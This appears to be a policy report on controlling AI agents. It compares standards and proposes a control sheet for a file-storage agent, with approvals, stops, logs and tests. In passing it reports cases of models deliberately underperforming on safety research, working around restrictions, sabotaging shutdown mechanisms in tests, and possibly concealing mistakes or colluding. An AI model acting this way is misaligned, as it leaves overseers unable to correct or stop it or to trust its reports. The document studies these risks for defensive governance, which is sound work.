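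Four fields are too few to show which advantage matters most, especially since the weapons talks lack all of them to some degree. But a regulator is not always necessary if the rule is narrow and nobody gives up much. In 1995, members of the same convention banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, although they had no regulator over them then either. The weapon was easy to describe by its purpose, and most armies could do without it.

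Autonomy is harder to define this way because it can improve almost any weapon. The chair of the expert group said the new description depends on what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose. When governments regulate a general capability, they gain wider coverage but accept less certainty. General-purpose AI agents pose the same difficulty, since the same agent can sort holiday photos or delete a company's accounts.

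### Agents without a fixed domain

No regulator has to approve the storage agent, but trading offers another way to control entry. Rule 15c3-5 places its duty on brokers because customers' orders pass through them. All the agent's deletions pass through the storage system, so the storage provider could enforce a limit without understanding the model. But the provider would need a reason to do so. Brokers check orders because the SEC can punish them if they don't, while a storage provider that refuses too many deletions may lose customers.

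Failures by AI agents are harder to measure than failures in trading. Knight knew within an hour that it had lost a large sum, but the storage company might learn of its loss only when an auditor asks for the accounts. An agent that quietly does poor work, as GPT-6 Astra did on safety research, may leave no single event to report.

A general-purpose agent also has no operational design domain, and suppliers often present this as its main attraction. The company that deploys it can create one by limiting its folders, tools and working hours. Waymo's experience suggests that a limit is more reliable if the agent doesn't have to recognise when it applies. The storage system can enforce "only these folders", which is like a boundary on a map. "No files that anyone might still need" depends on the agent's recognition, as "no active construction zones" does on a driverless car's.

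There is also no single safe state for every task. The definition in ISO/IEC TS 8200 can cover any system, but somebody has to work out what it means for each task. An agent that stops halfway through a payroll may leave half the staff unpaid, and one that has sent emails cannot take them back. Stopping an agent that is defending a network may let an intruder in, much as switching off a missile defence would let missiles through.

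The comparison with machinery is weakest when an agent looks for a way around a limit. A saw cannot look for another power supply when someone presses its stop button, but in 2026 several AI models found other routes when a restriction blocked their task. A control that an agent can access is therefore much less dependable than the same control on a saw.

Machine builders have general standards, such as ISO 13850, and separate standards for particular types of machine, such as industrial robots. They did not need one safe state for every machine, either. Agents could have a general definition of a stop, with separate rules for deleting files, paying people and defending networks. A supplier whose agent did all three would have to meet each set of rules.

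## What would a shared framework built from existing standards contain?

A general standard for agents, with separate rules for particular tasks, could take much of its content from existing documents. The table compares five sources on seven parts of control. "Required" means that anyone claiming to follow the source must include that part, even if following the source is voluntary. The European column covers the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, mainly Article 14. The last column combines several developers' policies, which differ from one another.

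| | ISO/IEC TS 8200 | European oversight rules | Singapore's framework | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Frontier safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on authority | Absent | Absent | Advised: only the tools and data the task needs | Advised: a written scope for the system | Advised: Anthropic recommends restricting what models can access |
| Named responsible person | Absent | Required: competent overseers with authority | Advised: a person, a department or a supervising agent | Advised: clear roles | Required in some: Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer |
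| Triggers for approval | Absent | Absent, except for biometric identification | Advised: four kinds of trigger | Absent | Absent for an agent's actions |
| Monitoring and logs | Required: a controller can observe the system's state | Required: overseers can spot anomalies, and the system keeps logs | Advised: logs that nobody can delete | Advised: monitoring during use | Required in some: Anthropic must report on its monitoring |
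| Stop and recovery | Required: the system carries out a controller's instructions | Required: a halt in a safe state | Advised: ways to take agents offline | Advised: a way to switch the system off | Absent for single agents |
| Testing | Advised: tests of whether control works | Required: the provider sets the thresholds | Advised: repeated tests of whole workflows | Advised: suitable measures for each risk | Required: tests for dangerous abilities |
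| Outside checking | Absent | Absent for most systems | Absent | Advised: independent assessors, or staff from outside the development team | Required in some cases |

Every column has weaker provisions for recovery than for stopping. Article 14 may not require providers to make outputs reversible, and ISO/IEC only advises people to consider irreversible side effects carefully, especially in fields such as manufacturing.

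### Four questions

Glassman (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance Doesn't Have to Be Complicated*, argues that every serious framework comes down to the same four questions, so the frameworks do not really compete. The questions are what an agent may do, who is accountable for it, how people can stop it, and how the business proves all this.

The table supports a weaker claim, that the sources cover the four questions much better together than any one of them does alone. Only the Singapore and NIST frameworks address all four at least partly, and NIST's does little on the first because a written scope does not prevent an agent from going beyond it. ISO/IEC deliberately leaves open who is in charge. The European rules don't limit an agent's tools, and the frontier developers' conditions for halting a model would not help a customer stop one agent. Glassman answers the questions from different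 documents, including Article 14 for stopping an agent and ISO/IEC 42001 for proof.

The largest gap is in the row on approval. Only Singapore's framework has general criteria for when an agent must wait for a person's approval. Requiring that approval is the control most likely to have saved the storage company's accounts.

Agreement on topics also leaves a lot open. Suppose two suppliers both answer Glassman's questions about their storage agents:

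- The first supplier's agent deletes files only after a records manager consents. Its stop takes effect within a minute, and the supplier has tested it 300 times.
- The second supplier's agent deletes files unless someone objects within ten minutes. The IT department answers for it, its stop waits for the current folder to finish, and the supplier once demonstrated it to a customer.

None of the five sources sets a figure that would separate these products, such as a maximum time to stop or a minimum share of harmful requests that an approver must catch. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test against thresholds set in advance, but each provider chooses its own. The frontier policies also differ by company. METR found that they share many elements, but that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use while others concentrate on catastrophic risks.

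### Two proposals that combine sources

In February 2026, UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a profile that extends NIST's framework to agents. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports the profile's position that model-centred approaches cannot deal adequately with systems that pursue their own goals. The profile defines six levels of autonomy, from L0 to L5, and expands NIST's brief advice on switching systems off. According to Speeki's *The loss of control problem*, the additions include automatic shutdown when a risk passes a threshold, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards to prevent agents from evading shutdown.

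Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for managing agents' risks, but criticises its controls as too vague. For example, the profile recommends a human checkpoint after an agent has worked alone for a set time or made a set number of calls to other software. A checkpoint based on counting can come too late. If the storage agent paused after every 100 actions, it would stop ten times a day but could still delete the accounts on action 37.

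The harness receives each of an agent's tool requests separately and can hold any of them, so the article overstates its case when it argues that agents do not work in separate steps where anyone could insert a checkpoint. The control the article prefers, a person's approval before specified actions, depends on the harness being able to hold requests.

Its criticism of the shutdown advice is stronger. The profile cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100, but does not explain how its safeguards would hold against an agent that tried to work around them. It also treats shutdown as a matter of stopping a single agent.

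The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consulting firm Capgemini, proposes an authorisation profile for each use of an agent. A company that used one agent for both storage and payroll would need two profiles. The seven sections of a profile cover the agent's purpose, setting, authority, controls, test evidence, monitoring and sign-offs.

Each section also has a completion test, which makes the profile much easier to check than most voluntary frameworks. The authority section is complete only when the company has classified the agent's permissions as permitted, conditional or prohibited, and has assigned an approver to every action with serious consequences. The controls section is complete only when the live system enforces the controls and the company has tested ways to pause the agent, revoke its access and shut it down safely.

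The World Economic Forum also has a useful rule for chains of agents. An agent that works for another may do only what both have permission to do. Suppose the storage agent may delete only temporary files, and it asks another firm's agent to remove duplicates. Even if the second agent has permission to delete anything, it may delete only temporary files on this job.

But the company still sets its own risk tier and test thresholds, so two companies could complete the same profile to very different standards. The completion test for controls also requires only that nobody can bypass them "in normal operation". That probably doesn't cover an agent looking for a way around its limits, although the World Economic Forum separately recommends testing for attacks and deceptive behaviour.

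### Rules that software can enforce

A written profile doesn't stop an agent until someone turns it into rules that software checks. *Beyond Task Success*, a review of 24 sources, treats this step as the main gap between existing standards and working agents. It also offers a way to decide which rules software can enforce while an agent runs:

1. Can the software observe the event before it happens, or as it happens?
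2. Is the rule clear enough to apply automatically?
3. Is there time to intervene without defeating the task?
4. Could someone later reconstruct what happened?

Software can enforce a rule if the first three answers are yes. If any of them is no but the fourth is yes, the company has to rely mainly on records and audits. Some rules also depend on judgments that only people can make.

| Rule for the storage agent | Can software enforce it? | How the company applies it |
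|---|---|---|
| Never delete files from the finance archive. | Yes | The storage system blocks the request. |
| Never delete the only copy of a file. | Only if the storage system keeps an accurate index of copies | The storage system checks the index. |
| Read every request before approving it. | No, but logs show how long each request was open | An auditor checks response times and plants harmful requests. |
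| Never delete a file that somebody may still need. | No, because the rule is too vague | A person decides. |

Joshi and colleagues' prototype checks actions outside the model and is designed to express more than simple permissions. A company can write one rule for a class of files. If it prohibits deleting "accounting records" and later adds payroll files to that class, the prohibition covers them automatically. It can also rank its rules so that, for example, the finance director's signed permission overrides the general prohibition once the legal retention period ends. The prototype records which version of the rules applied to each decision, which would help an auditor check whether someone had relaxed the rules.

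However, checking actions one at a time can miss harm caused by several actions together. Suppose a file has two copies, and the agent deletes one because the other exists. If the index is a day out of date, it will still list the first copy that evening, so the agent could delete the second and still pass the check, leaving no copies. To prevent this, someone would have to anticipate the problem, and the company would have to update the index immediately after each deletion.

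### A minimal framework and its control sheet

A minimal framework for agents could combine eight requirements:

1. The company classes the agent's actions as permitted, conditional or prohibited, as the World Economic Forum proposes. It enforces the list outside the model where it can, as IMDA advises.
2. One named person answers for the agent, as the World Economic Forum recommends. Whoever approves its actions meets the definition in California's rules on automated decisions, which apply from January 2027. According to Glassman, that person must understand the system's output, weigh it against other information and have the authority to change the decision.
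3. The agent waits for consent before high-stakes or irreversible actions, which come from IMDA's list of triggers. The company decides in advance which actions these are, as the cybersecurity agencies advise.
4. The agent has its own identity, which is one of NIST's principles for agents. Nobody can delete its logs, a rule that comes from IMDA.
5. A stop brings the agent to a safe state as TS 8200 defines it. The agent then stays stopped until a person resets it, as ISO 13850 requires of machines.
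6. The company tests both the stop and the approvers. TS 8200 supplies the kinds of test for the stop. For the approvers, the World Economic Forum recommends regular exercises with cases whose correct answers the company already knows.
7. An outside assessor repeats some of the tests. The audits for AIUC-1, the private certification standard, already combine a review of documents with attempts to make the agent misbehave.
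8. A new model, tool or permission triggers a review. IMDA lists such triggers, and the World Economic Forum requires fresh approval before an agent gains more authority.

The storage company could turn these requirements into a single control sheet. The figures below are only examples.

| Item | Entry for the storage agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted | List files in the folders on its credentials, and move old files to cheaper storage. |
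| Conditional | Delete any file permanently. |
| Prohibited | Open the finance archive, delete records that the law requires the company to keep, change its own permissions, or write to the log. |
| Owner | The head of IT |
| Approver | The records manager. The engineer who wants the savings may not approve deletions. |
| Approval | Each request lists the folders, the date of last use and the number of other copies. Consent covers only those folders and expires at the end of the run. No answer means no. |
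| Monitoring | The storage system logs every action and alerts the engineer on call after 100 deletions in an hour. |
| Stop | The software finishes or undoes the current move, and the storage system cancels the agent's credentials within 60 seconds even if the software fails. Only the head of IT can restore them. |
| Recovery | Deleted files remain recoverable for 90 days. |
| Tests | Before launch, 300 stops, including some at the most dangerous moment of a move. Afterwards, two planted harmful requests a week. |
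| Outside check | An assessor repeats a sample of the tests once a year and after any new model, tool or permission. |

If all 300 stops succeed, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 1% under similar conditions. If the records manager catches around 80% of the roughly 100 requests planted each year, the company will know the true catch rate to within about 8 percentage points.

The sheet would probably have saved the accounts. The storage system can lock the backup folder only if someone has marked it as containing accounting records. Suppose the company fails to mark 10% of such folders, and the records manager wrongly approves 20% of the requests to delete them. If these mistakes are independent, the agent will delete 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the folders. The figure could be higher, because a badly named folder might mislead both whoever marks the folders and the records manager.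 The last protection would then be the 90-day recovery period, which might already have ended when the auditor in this case arrived after about three months.

These controls don't have to delay most of the agent's work. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer and needs an engineer's approval for another 30%. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

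Outside tests can also be fairly simple. In another of IMDA's cases, the consultancy Knovel tested whether a property company's agent would reveal information to staff who had no right to see it. Knovel tested 28 combinations of seven user accounts and four areas of data, using indirect questions to try to get the agent to reveal restricted information. An assessor could likewise try each of the storage agent's credentials on each folder.

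### Would a common minimum do harm?

One objection to a common minimum is that suppliers will treat it as the maximum. Suppose 80 of 100 suppliers offer no recovery period and 20 offer 120 days. A standard then requires 30 days, and all 100 suppliers settle on that figure. Customers of the first 80 benefit if they notice a loss within a week. Customers who notice after three months gain nothing, and those who use one of the other 20 lose protection.

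The harm comes from setting the minimum too low and from hiding the differences above it. A standard could require each supplier to publish its actual recovery period, stopping time and test results, so that buyers could still favor the better suppliers. That would give suppliers some reason to exceed the minimum, but only if buyers read the figures, and many buyers of storage agents might look only at the price.

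A second objection is that early standards lock in bad practice. The objection applies mainly to test methods, so a standard could keep those out of its main text and still set rules for credentials and logs. Frequent revision also helps. IMDA released version 1.5 of its framework about four months after the first version. A formal standard could not change that fast, but it could refer to a separate set of test cases that a smaller group updates every year.

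The third objection is that paperwork replaces control, and the storage company could fill in the whole sheet without changing anything. To reduce this risk, the World Economic Forum wants its profiles to become machine-readable so that software can enforce them. If the sheet prohibited access to the finance archive, the storage system would block it automatically. Software could not enforce the lines that depend on the records manager thinking carefully.

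Outside tests are a better check on those lines, and they can find faults that documents don't show. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

But some paperwork does improve control. Glassman describes a consumer business that gave its customer service agent a generous budget for credits but no single owner. The credits rose slowly for weeks because each team assumed another was watching. The company fixed this in one meeting by naming an owner, setting a ceiling and asking for a weekly report. This is only one adviser's anecdote, but the storage agent could easily have the same problem.

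### What the existing sources do not supply

The most obvious gap is the pass marks. Under the control sheet, the storage system has 60 seconds to cancel the agent's credentials, but no source explains whether that is fast enough for a storage agent. There is also no agreed minimum for the share of planted requests that an approver should catch, or maximum for false alarms. Someone would have to collect results from many companies before choosing sensible figures.

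The sources also lack a binding general definition of approval. IMDA advises denying an action when no approver is available, but a supplier could accept that and still argue that a customer who received a ten-minute warning was available and chose not to object. A common standard would have to state that silence never counts as consent for an irreversible action, or list the cases where it does.

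It is also unclear which changes are large enough to require new tests. IMDA gives refining an agent's instructions as an example of a minor change that may need only a light review. But the experiment by Okamoto and colleagues showed that a small change to the instructions can sharply reduce a model's compliance. Testing with a few planted requests after every such edit would be a sensible precaution, though nobody has established how many are enough.

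Chains of agents remain difficult too. The World Economic Forum's rule limits what the second agent may do, but it doesn't ensure that a stop order reaches that agent or require its owner to obey it. The Forum also doesn't say what should happen when agents from two companies work under conflicting limits.

Finally, no source has a reliable test for an agent that hides what it is doing. Speeki's *Measuring agentic AI risk* lists deception and collusion between agents among the risks that current methods do not reliably capture. NIST's framework advises organisations to document the risks they cannot measure, so the storage company could add a line to its control sheet: "We have not established whether the agent would conceal a mistake."
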